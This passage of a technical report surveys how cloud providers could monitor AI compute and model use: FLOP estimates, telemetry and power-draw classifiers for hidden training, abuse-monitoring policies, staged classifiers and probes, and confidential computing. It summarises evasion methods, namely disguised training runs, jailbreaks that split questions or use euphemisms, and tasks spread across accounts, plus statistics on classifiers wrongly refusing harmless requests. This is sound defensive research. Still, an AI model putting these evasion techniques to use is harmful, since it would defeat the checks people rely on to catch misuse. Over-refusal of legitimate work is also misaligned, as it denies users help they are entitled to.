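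Published estimates vary for similar reasons. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the 16-bit speed above, the formula gives about 38,000, so they must have assumed a slower speed. Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives it as 10²⁰ operations per second together with a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s if one counts 16-bit operations and about 50,000 if one counts 8-bit operations, so a legal threshold on FLOP or speed should state the number format.

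A developer can also calculate its training compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 5.5 trillion tokens would therefore need about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is consistent with running 760 H100s for 90 days. If a customer declared that model but used ten times as many chips over the same period, the provider would have a good reason to ask what the rest were doing. Nobody currently makes this comparison for regulators. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check.

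### Measured use, and what it leaves out

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, based on an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, based on hardware readings. The theoretical budget is enough to identify the few customers who could have trained a frontier model, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. For an empirical estimate, the provider can count instructions on the chips, measure the data moving in and out of their memory, or track the traffic between machines. If none of these is possible, it can use measurements of power consumption.

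Power draw doesn't rise in proportion to useful work, so a provider that estimates computing use from power has to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip. The "GPU utilisation" percentage in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time in which the chip was running anything. A chip can show 100% while working at a third of its peak arithmetic rate, and a provider that used that percentage to calculate total computing use would overestimate it threefold.

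Even an exact count of a customer's computing use gives only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because it includes crashed attempts, small experiments and any other work the customer did. The same total, such as 760 chips busy for 90 days, could come from training one large model or serving a popular chatbot. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, since a customer could train part of a model with one provider and continue with another. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, as Ansari describes it, the provider would set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold so that it learns of a large run before the run ends.

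In principle, the chip itself could record how much computing it does. Ansari grades twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness. Billing records are on the top step because providers can use them now, while on-chip metering is two steps lower because it still needs research. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and did not harden them against tampering. One more tamper-resistant design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another would put a guard processor between the chip and the outside world, though how much this would slow the chip is unknown. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to carry the meter.

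### Why training leaves a pattern

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Inference uses only forward passes. A training run repeats all three phases thousands of times at a steady pace, and this repetition shows up in almost any measurement of the chip.

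The phases also use the hardware differently. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power draw dips briefly. When many chips train one model, they also have to combine their corrections at each step, which causes regular bursts of traffic on the links between them.

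*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* relies heavily on energy use. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, and an operator can't avoid this physical difference without giving up the learning. The difference is of limited use to a monitor that sees no content, because the monitor doesn't know how much text a chip has processed. A chip running inference on three times as much text may use just as much energy as one that trains. Average power is still a useful clue, because inference in Microsoft's data centres tends to draw less power than training, but it works best together with the rhythm.

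Heim and colleagues list cruder signs of a frontier-scale training run: tens of thousands of chips on one fast network, a nearly constant load, regular communication among machines and little internet traffic. The providers they interviewed often already collected such data to tune their services. A landlord who sees only the electricity meter can tell that a tenant runs a lot of chips, but not necessarily that the tenant is training AI, because a climate model or molecular simulation can draw power just as steadily.

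### Building and testing a classifier

Heim and colleagues propose a process for building a classifier. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model, of which there may be only a few. It runs known jobs on them, records the readings and labels each recording with the type of job. It then either sets thresholds by hand or trains a program to predict the label from the readings. In operation, the provider compares the classifier's output with what the customer has declared, and staff follow up cases where the classification is uncertain.

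Researchers often use a random forest for the prediction, which is a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings, such as whether the average power is above a certain level or whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. The most common result among the trees becomes the prediction.

If the first half of a job is in the training data and the second half is in the test data, a classifier can score well just by recognising the job. Careful researchers therefore put each run entirely in one set or the other. For a harder test, they keep every run of a particular program, AI model or type of chip out of the training data. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what was kept out.

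In earlier work, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads by model design, across ten designs. They were trained on a public Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of readings from more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, using standard software on a few types of machine. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

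### The telemetry experiment

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* used readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves. The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They recorded nine values every second, including power, temperature, memory in use and clock speed. They collected 445,310 sets of readings from about 117 GPU-hours, none of which contained code, training data or weights.

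The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model in 98.2% of 30-second stretches from runs it had not seen. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings. The paper calls these results a baseline without disguises, but they are based on 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include the 421 in which the researchers had disguised the training.

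When the researchers held back one ordinary program at a time and trained only on undisguised work, accuracy averaged 97.6%. When they held back one GPU model at a time, it was above 99% for all nine. The second result is less surprising because many of the same programs had run on the other eight models, but it is still good news for a provider, which has to install new kinds of chips every year or two. A classifier trained on only one consumer chip did much worse on data-centre chips, where its accuracy was often below 50%, or worse than chance.

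The "zero overhead" of the title means that reading the nine values once a second doesn't measurably slow the customer's job. Detailed profiling tools can slow a job far more. *WAVE*, a system that reads 24 performance counters to distinguish types of inference, adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. The nine readings also need little storage. For 760 chips over 90 days, they come to about 53 billion numbers, which fit on an ordinary disk. The staff needed to investigate doubtful cases are a separate expense.

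Access to the readings is a bigger problem than overhead. The experiment assumes that the customer controls its own programs but not the operating system, as on a service where the provider manages the cluster and the customer submits jobs. On many infrastructure services, however, the customer runs the operating system, including the driver that reports the nine values. The provider would then have to install an agent inside the customer's machine, with the customer's consent, and trust the data it sends back. Some readings, such as power and temperature, are often available through a separate management controller on the server, but nobody has shown that those alone would give 98%.

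### The power-draw experiment

A chip can be measured from outside, without involving the customer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was the idle chip. They recorded each model in three kinds of training and in inference, with ten fresh runs of each, giving 510 recordings of training and 170 of inference.

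Their classifier first decides whether a job is AI and then whether it is training or inference. It was correct 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data, whereas guessing "training" every time would have been correct 55% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955. For each class, F1 combines the share of recordings that the classifier correctly identifies with the share of its labels that are correct. The macro average gives all three classes equal weight. This matters because a classifier could do badly on the 170 inference recordings and still have high overall accuracy.

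Training stood out mainly through the optimiser update. Most of the useful information lay below 20 kHz, and the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only one in 256 samples. A provider could therefore use much slower and cheaper instruments, but it would still have to fit one to every chip it wanted to monitor, or at least to a random selection. An outside regulator would also need access to the building and a way to make sure nobody tampers with the probes.

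In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signals that remain usable when neither the machine nor the chip's own counters can be trusted. They time computations and memory accesses on the chip, because these timings change when other work is competing for it. The timings indicate whether the chip is in use and how heavily. This method is a fallback for when better readings are unavailable, and the measurements use some power.

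### When the operator disguises its work

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Both experiments have since done so. In the telemetry study, a classifier trained only on honest workloads caught either nearly all of the hidden training or none of it, depending on the disguise. After the researchers added disguised examples to its training data, its average accuracy on disguises not in that data rose to 95.2%, or 92.2% including attackers who knew how the classifier worked. Against those attackers, detection fell to between 43 and 87%.

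Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on four ways of disguising a training run, each time after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the hidden training for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98% without flagging any of the honest recordings used to set the rule.

Disguising a training run also makes it more expensive. In the power-draw experiment, disguise cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so an operator would pay 1.4 to 3.3 times as much in chip rental for the same amount of training. That would seriously deter an operator whose run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but not one whose job costs a few hundred dollars.

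These results favour the provider more than earlier writers expected, but they do not guarantee that a scheme designed around them would work.

The people who built the detectors also devised the attacks, and a customer with a large budget might find better ones. A provider should retrain its classifier regularly and keep the details secret, since attacks that used inside knowledge were the most effective in the tests.

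### From one chip to a shared cluster

A frontier training run is much larger than a laboratory test. The telemetry study used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, with models of 4 to 21 billion weights. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, each of which handles a slice of the model or the data and often waits for the others. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a single step of a very large run can last longer than five seconds, so a five-second recording may be too short.

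Larger training runs are also easier to recognise. In the telemetry study, the classifier recognised training on several chips more easily than training on one, and it caught at least 99.6% of multi-chip training even under unfamiliar disguises. The chips have to exchange data in characteristic ways, which gives the monitor another signal that the customer would have to hide. A 90-day run also provides far more evidence than a laboratory recording, with about 259,000 half-minute periods per chip.

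The provider has to combine that evidence sensibly. If the classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of half-minute stretches, a chip running only honest inference sets off about 88 false alarms a day. Judging whole jobs instead of half-minutes would remove most of them, but not all, because a job that resembles training in one half-minute will probably resemble it in the next. If very few customers are hiding anything, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

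Shared hardware also makes training runs harder to recognise. A customer may train and serve models on the same machines, or move chips between the two tasks several times a day. Providers sometimes divide a chip among several customers, in which case a probe on the power cable measures all of them at once. Chips also fail, jobs restart and software changes every few weeks. Providers rarely know for certain what their customers were running, so they have few reliably labelled real examples and must learn mostly from their own test jobs.

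Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to favour the better attempts. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, and developers often do it on separate machines. A classifier could correctly label most of the chips in those machines "inference" while the customer was training a frontier model. Neither experiment lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs, although it takes up a growing share of developers' computing. Neither tested whether recommender systems, which the November rule exempts, could be recognised.

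A provider could start where these problems matter least, by applying the classifier only to customers with enough chips for a very large run, asking them in advance what they intend to do, and looking for mismatches between their plans and the classifier's results that last for days. Ansari rates classification as ready for use where customers cooperate and as a near-term prospect where they don't. The later experiments support the first rating and make the second more plausible, but nobody has yet published a test on a commercial cluster with thousands of chips and real customers.

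### Why FLOP says less about risk than it did

Even with a perfect count of training FLOP, a regulator would learn less about danger than it could have a few years ago. The EU's threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so more models now cross it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The AI Act allows changes to the threshold but contains no formula for making them.

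Raising the threshold does not address models that become dangerous with little training. Extra computation during use can make a model dangerous, and Goemans and colleagues describe other ways this can happen. For example, developers and users can give a model tools and instructions that let it work through a long task. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Building such a system takes skill and some computing power, but once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

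Data can matter even more. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. On such a task, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶, but the provider would record only the smaller number. Similarly, when a customer fine-tunes a finished model by training it a little further, the provider bills only for that small step. The much larger original run is in somebody else's records, perhaps from years before.

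FLOP remains useful for deciding which customers deserve attention. New capabilities are still most likely to appear first in the largest runs, which are few enough for a provider to examine individually. But a low FLOP total is weak evidence that a customer's work is harmless.

### Unusual inference

Since so much now depends on how people use a model, a provider might also monitor inference for abnormal patterns. Goemans and colleagues think this could work in principle for tasks that are open to misuse and benefit from large amounts of computation, such as searching code for security flaws.

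A rough calculation supports their doubt that such work would stand out. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to read or write one token. If an attacker's program processed 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred long books, it would use 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take one H100 about 40 hours at 10% utilisation. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that 760 chips do in 90 days. Even if the attacker did a thousand times as much, their usage would still look like that of a medium-sized software company.

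The increases that matter may be small in relative terms, too. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. But a customer's use can easily double in a week when the customer launches a product or works through a backlog of documents. An alarm set to catch a doubling would therefore go off constantly, while one set to catch a hundredfold increase would miss most of the increases an attacker needs.

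Training is easier to recognise than harmful inference because it includes a backward pass and an update to the model's weights, which inference lacks. The chips do the same arithmetic whether a model is explaining a recipe or planning a break-in, and the classifiers in the 2026 experiments would correctly label both as inference. A provider can look for a departure from the customer's history or declared business, such as a small translation agency suddenly running a large model around the clock. That may justify asking the customer about it.

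Measuring computing use would not help identify an attacker whose cover story matches the workload. A security company that searches a client's code for flaws and a criminal group that searches the same code for a way in could run the same model on the same chips for the same number of hours. They differ in whether the code's owner hired them and in what they intend to do with the results, and data on chip-hours, power and network traffic would not show either difference.

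## Reading prompts and outputs, and what it costs

A prompt can reveal a purpose that chip-hours and power readings can't. For instance, someone who asks how to hide activity on a network from its owner is probably not working for that owner. Content-based monitoring involves searching prompts, outputs and other customer data for such evidence, automatically or through human reviewers.

### Managed services and rented machines

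A managed model service runs on the provider's own software, so the provider can check a prompt when it arrives or an answer before it goes out, without touching the customer's systems. It can also read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

On a rented machine, traffic usually stays encrypted until it reaches the customer's software. To read a prompt, the provider would have to copy the machine's memory through the hypervisor and work out how an unfamiliar program arranges its data. It would have to do this continuously, despite having promised customers not to watch them. Goemans and colleagues think that content checks on rented hardware may have to wait for advances in confidential computing, and they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable even then.

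SageMaker, the AWS service on which customers deploy models of their own choice, is an in-between case. When a customer uses it to run a model from Amazon's Nova Forge programme, AWS applies automated classifiers to the content, with no human review, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. A provider can evidently attach checks to a model it supplies, but it cannot do this when a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a bare machine. Running a model that way is the obvious choice for anyone who wants to avoid content checks and can accept a somewhat weaker model.

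### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google do by default

The three largest providers all run automated checks on their model services, but they differ in what they keep and who may read it. The table is based on their documentation as of autumn 2026: AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Microsoft's data privacy page for the models it sells directly, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google has renamed its service from Vertex AI to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

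| Service and models | What the provider keeps for abuse checks | Who may read it | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags it | Customers approved for zero retention |
| Bedrock: OpenAI models, except the gpt-oss family | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Nobody; the analysis is automated | Eligible customers who ask for zero retention |
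| Azure: models sold directly by Microsoft, including OpenAI's | Samples of flagged traffic; no period stated | Microsoft staff, if automated review can't settle the matter | Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" |
| Google: most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff, if a classifier flags a prompt | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
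| Google: Claude Mythos and Fable; OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | Projects for which the model's developer approves zero retention |

Many other models on Bedrock leave no such record. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose prompts and outputs AWS doesn't retain, whatever setting the customer chooses. Fable 5, however, responds only if the customer has switched on a mode called "aws_review". AWS also checks images for child sexual abuse material, and it may keep and review what it finds and report it to the authorities.

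In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Simon (2025) pointed out that a September 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation gave a storage period of up to thirty days, and that the sentence had since disappeared. The current text describes who may open the stored prompts and from what kind of workstation, but not when Microsoft deletes them.

These rules changed quickly in 2026. In April, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or outputs and no storage of either. In August, Google's page still had a form for customers to request an opt-out from prompt logging, and Google Cloud applied its strictest tier only to Anthropic's models. By late November, the form was gone and four families of OpenAI models had joined that tier. Customers must now normally accept retention of all prompts and outputs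 to use several of the most capable models. Terms for the same model can also differ between providers. Google's customers must agree to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while AWS retains the data without sharing it with Anthropic.

The widest exemptions go to large or well-known customers. Microsoft considers requests to modify abuse monitoring only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. If it approves a request, it stops storing that customer's prompts for human review, though automated review may continue. Google automatically exempts Master Agreement customers from prompt logging on most of its own models. There is a good argument for these exemptions, since the provider already knows who these customers are and many of them handle confidential records. But someone else can gain access to a known customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing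 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) reports that some attempts at misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026, customers can store their activity data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send warnings to the customer's security team, without any Anthropic employee needing to read it. A bank could catch a thief or a rogue employee this way. The arrangement offers much less protection when the customer itself is the attacker, because the warnings go to that customer's own security team.

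### A staged pipeline

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that having a second language model read every prompt and output might double the cost of the service if the monitor were as capable as the model it watched. Providers therefore use a pipeline in which each stage handles less traffic than the one before and costs more per exchange.

A cheap check runs on every exchange. It can be oversensitive, because an alarm only sends the exchange to a stronger model and the user notices nothing. The stronger model clears the exchange or stops it. The provider stores what the stronger model flagged and deletes the rest, and a person reads the stored cases that still look serious. Goemans and colleagues propose a similar pipeline for managed services, in which the provider would keep and inspect logs only when a high-precision filter flags a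 particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated part of such a system, which Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check, which uses little computing power, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger one, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined both scores, with slightly more weight on the first, and would have refused 0.05% of requests. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-off points instead. Their system uses the first check's result alone when the score is very low or very high, and calls a language model only for scores in between.

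Microsoft says its pipeline also scores each customer's behaviour over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the user seems to intend it. One sign of intent is repeated attempts at jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to ignore its safeguards. A language model reviews samples of the suspicious traffic without storing them, and a person steps in if the model's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

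Each stage of the pipeline adds misses. If the cheap check catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the stronger model catches 95% of those, the two together catch about 90%. Later stages cannot recover what the cheap check misses, so a designer should set its threshold according to how many misses are tolerable, then see whether the stronger model can handle the number of exchanges passed to it.

### Computation

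The best-known figure for the computation that content checks add to inference, 23.7%, is out of date. It comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one language model to screen prompts and another to screen answers. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers stopped more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. In another much-quoted result, testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, but they were testing an earlier prototype that, unlike the later system, refused far too many harmless requests.

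Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This was more robust but needed about 50% more computation. They then offset the increase by putting a lighter model in front of the classifier, and later replaced that model with a probe. A probe is a tiny classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects. It needs little computation because the model has already processed the text. On a model with 27 billion weights, a simple probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

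| Design | Cost relative to the older pair | Approximate addition to inference cost | Production requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 24% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheaper model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

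The 3.5% is a share of the older system's cost, not of inference cost. The third column multiplies each relative cost by 23.7%, assuming that the older pair cost about the same in both papers. The result for the newest design agrees with the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives in its announcement.

Other developers report similar results. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe backed up by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, and Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, built at Reflection AI for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output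 by only 0.6%.

That 0.6% leaves out the extra GPU that ran the probe. If eight GPUs serve a model, a ninth is 12.5% more hardware, although a large service could presumably share one probe GPU among several copies of the model. Alfano and colleagues also report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. They set both to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless sessions, a false-alarm rate that suits a check that passes cases on to another one but is too high for a check that blocks users by itself.

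Probes have weaknesses that don't show up in average results. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a harmful sentence can get lost among thousands of harmless ones. A design that scores the most suspicious passage instead of averaging over the whole text did better. They also say that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Because a probe uses the internal numbers of one particular model, a provider that hosts dozens of models needs a probe for each, and a new one when a model changes.

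Staging keeps the total cost down because the stronger model reads only what the cheap check flags. Suppose the cheap check adds 1% to the cost of inference and the stronger model would add 25% if it read everything. If the stronger model reads only 5% of the traffic, it adds 1.25%, for a total of 2.25%. The 5% should be measured in tokens, because attempts to evade a filter can be long. If 5% of exchanges are flagged and they are three times the average length, the stronger model reads 15% of the tokens and the total rises to 4.75%.

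### Delay and storage

A check that needs the complete answer delays the user. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write, and the user would see nothing during that time. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having their classifier score the answer after every token, so the service could display text immediately and stop as soon as the score got too high. Such a service still has to stop quickly once an answer is flagged. In their tests, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success depended on that error.

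Providers can also analyse stored traffic later, as AWS does for the models in the table. This adds no delay, but it can't prevent the first harmful answer, so it suits misuse that develops over days and is of little use against someone who needs only one such answer.

Text takes up little space. If 100 million conversations a day average 2,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, 30 days of them would take 24 terabytes, which would fit on a couple of large hard disks. Keeping only a flagged 5% would reduce that to 1.2 terabytes. The saving matters more for agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves. At an average of 200,000 tokens per session, storing the same number of sessions would take 2,400 terabytes.

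Protecting the logs is probably a bigger burden than storing them. A month of other companies' prompts contains source code, contracts and medical questions, which would be valuable to a thief. Google's abuse logs aren't covered by the encryption keys that customers control, so customers can't block Google's access to them. Under Anthropic's new scheme, customers can hold the keys, but they pay their cloud provider for storage and for moving data in and out.

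### Wrongful refusals and reviewers

Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 380,000 additional refusals a day on a service with 100 million daily requests. At 0.05%, the newer system from Cunningham and colleagues would refuse 50,000. That rate comes from a month-long trial in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The improvement is smaller in a like-for-like comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design. Two of their intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

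Refusals affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. The problem is worse in cybersecurity because, as Kramár and colleagues note, a request to attack a system closely resembles defenders' everyday work. A chemist or security tester who gets refusals every day may move to another provider, and this loss would be hard to see in an average over all users.

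Human review is also expensive, and better chips don't make it cheaper. If 0.01% of 100 million daily conversations go to a human reviewer, that is 10,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, they take 833 hours, or about 104 full-time reviewers on duty every day. If reviewers work five days a week, covering all seven days takes about 146 employees, before holidays and sickness. If people had to read everything that a system like Anthropic's flags, at a rate of 0.05%, 521 reviewers would need to be on duty. Sessions in which an agent has worked for hours take longer to judge. At half an hour each, 10,000 cases would occupy 625 reviewers.

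For a service that spends $1 billion a year on inference, a 2.25% overhead costs $22.5 million. If each of the 146 reviewers costs $100,000, they add $14.6 million. At the 1% overhead Anthropic now reports, computation would cost $10 million, less than the reviewers. Specialists who can tell vaccine research from weapons research, or a penetration test from a break-in, are also harder to find than GPUs. This is why Microsoft has a language model review flagged cases before a person does, although it concedes that detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review.

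### Harmless-looking parts of a larger task

A classifier detects only what its developers built it to detect. Anthropic's covers certain weapons and Reflection AI's covers cyberattacks, so neither would detect a large fraud. Users can also disguise requests on the subjects a classifier does cover. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question across several functions in a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

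The exchange classifier was a response to both tricks, which also make the model's answers less accurate. In a test with difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such disguises. The large gap between the two disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less. The counts of serious jailbreaks in the table are too small to rank the newer designs, since one success in 198,000 attempts could easily have been two. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two language models, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

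Splitting a task over many conversations is harder to counter. An attacker can use three accounts to ask for a network scanner, a program that tests passwords and a way to copy files, each on a different day. System administrators make requests like these all the time. Reading one conversation in full doesn't help if the related requests are in other accounts. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It considers automated analysis of each interaction followed by immediate deletion insufficient against the most sophisticated misuse.

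This is a problem for the staged pipeline, which protects privacy mainly by keeping only what a classifier has flagged, and so deletes the harmless-looking parts of a larger task. A provider must either keep much more than it can justify for each exchange on its own or miss many split tasks. The choice is difficult to judge from outside because Anthropic hasn't published figures on how many such cases it has found through its 30 days of logs. Even full retention doesn't help when the attacker divides the task among different providers.

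Instead of the text, a provider could store something less revealing, such as only the classifier's scores for each account, which would show if a user regularly comes close to the limit. Google processes the logs of its cyber-permissive Gemini model into "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words, which let a computer recognise that two texts share passages without anyone reading either. Shingles could link accounts that use the same attack script, but they are less likely to link the scanner, the password tester and the file copier, which have no wording in common.

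### Summaries that hide individual users

Providers can also study how people use a model without reading anyone's conversations. A language model summarizes each conversation in one line, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. Analysts see only the size of each remaining group and a description of it, such as "users asking for help with phishing emails". Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. Goemans and colleagues want more work on privacy-preserving ways to share statistics about AI use, so that governments and researchers can prepare for AI's effects on society.

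Summaries can replace much of the casual reading of logs. They can show that a new jailbreak is spreading, that a classifier keeps blocking nurses who ask about drug doses, or that an unforeseen kind of misuse has become common. A sample is enough for most of this. If writing a summary costs 25% as much as the conversation itself, summarising one conversation in a hundred adds 0.25% to the cost of inference. A regulator could receive figures from these summaries every month without learning what any one customer had asked.

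Group summaries of sampled exchanges are a poor substitute for checking each exchange. A summary written the next day can't stop an answer, and a 1% sample misses 99 out of 100 one-off requests. If the system discards groups with fewer than 1,000 accounts to protect privacy, it also discards a criminal ring with five. The provider can't suspend anyone based on a group description, because it doesn't identify an account. To find the person responsible, the provider would have to keep a link between each summary and its source account. Its employees could then look up any other user too, so users' privacy would depend on who has permission to follow the links.

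## Confidential computing: what it hides and what it can prove

The privacy safeguards described so far depend on a provider's rules about which employees may open which logs. Confidential computing replaces some of those rules with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a processor works on it. The protected area of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

A customer can use a TEE to hide its prompts, code and model weights from the provider. But the same hardware can prove to an outsider which program is running inside it, and that program could be a monitor.

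### How a protected machine starts

A processor's maker burns a secret key into each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. No software on the machine can read the key, but the chip can use it to sign statements that outsiders can trace back to the maker.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, which developers had to write specifically for them. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software runs in them unchanged. When the provider starts a confidential virtual machine, the processor creates a temporary key for it and uses that key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt data coming back. The provider's hypervisor still allocates memory, disk space and network connections, but it can read only encrypted data.

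While the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the number. The hashes of the firmware, operating system and startup programs form the machine's "measurement".

The customer then asks for an attestation and sends a new random number with the request. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, which prevents the provider from reusing an old attestation. The customer checks the signature against the processor maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

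Until this point, the provider has stored the customer's weights and data only in encrypted form. The customer's key server sends the decryption key only after the attestation succeeds. If the provider had started a modified operating system that copied data out, the measurement would not match the expected value and the key server would not send the key.

### The link to the GPU

GPUs are separate devices, connected to the processor by a link that the provider could tap. Nvidia added a confidential mode with the H100. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how the mode works from patents, talks, the one open part of the software and experiments.

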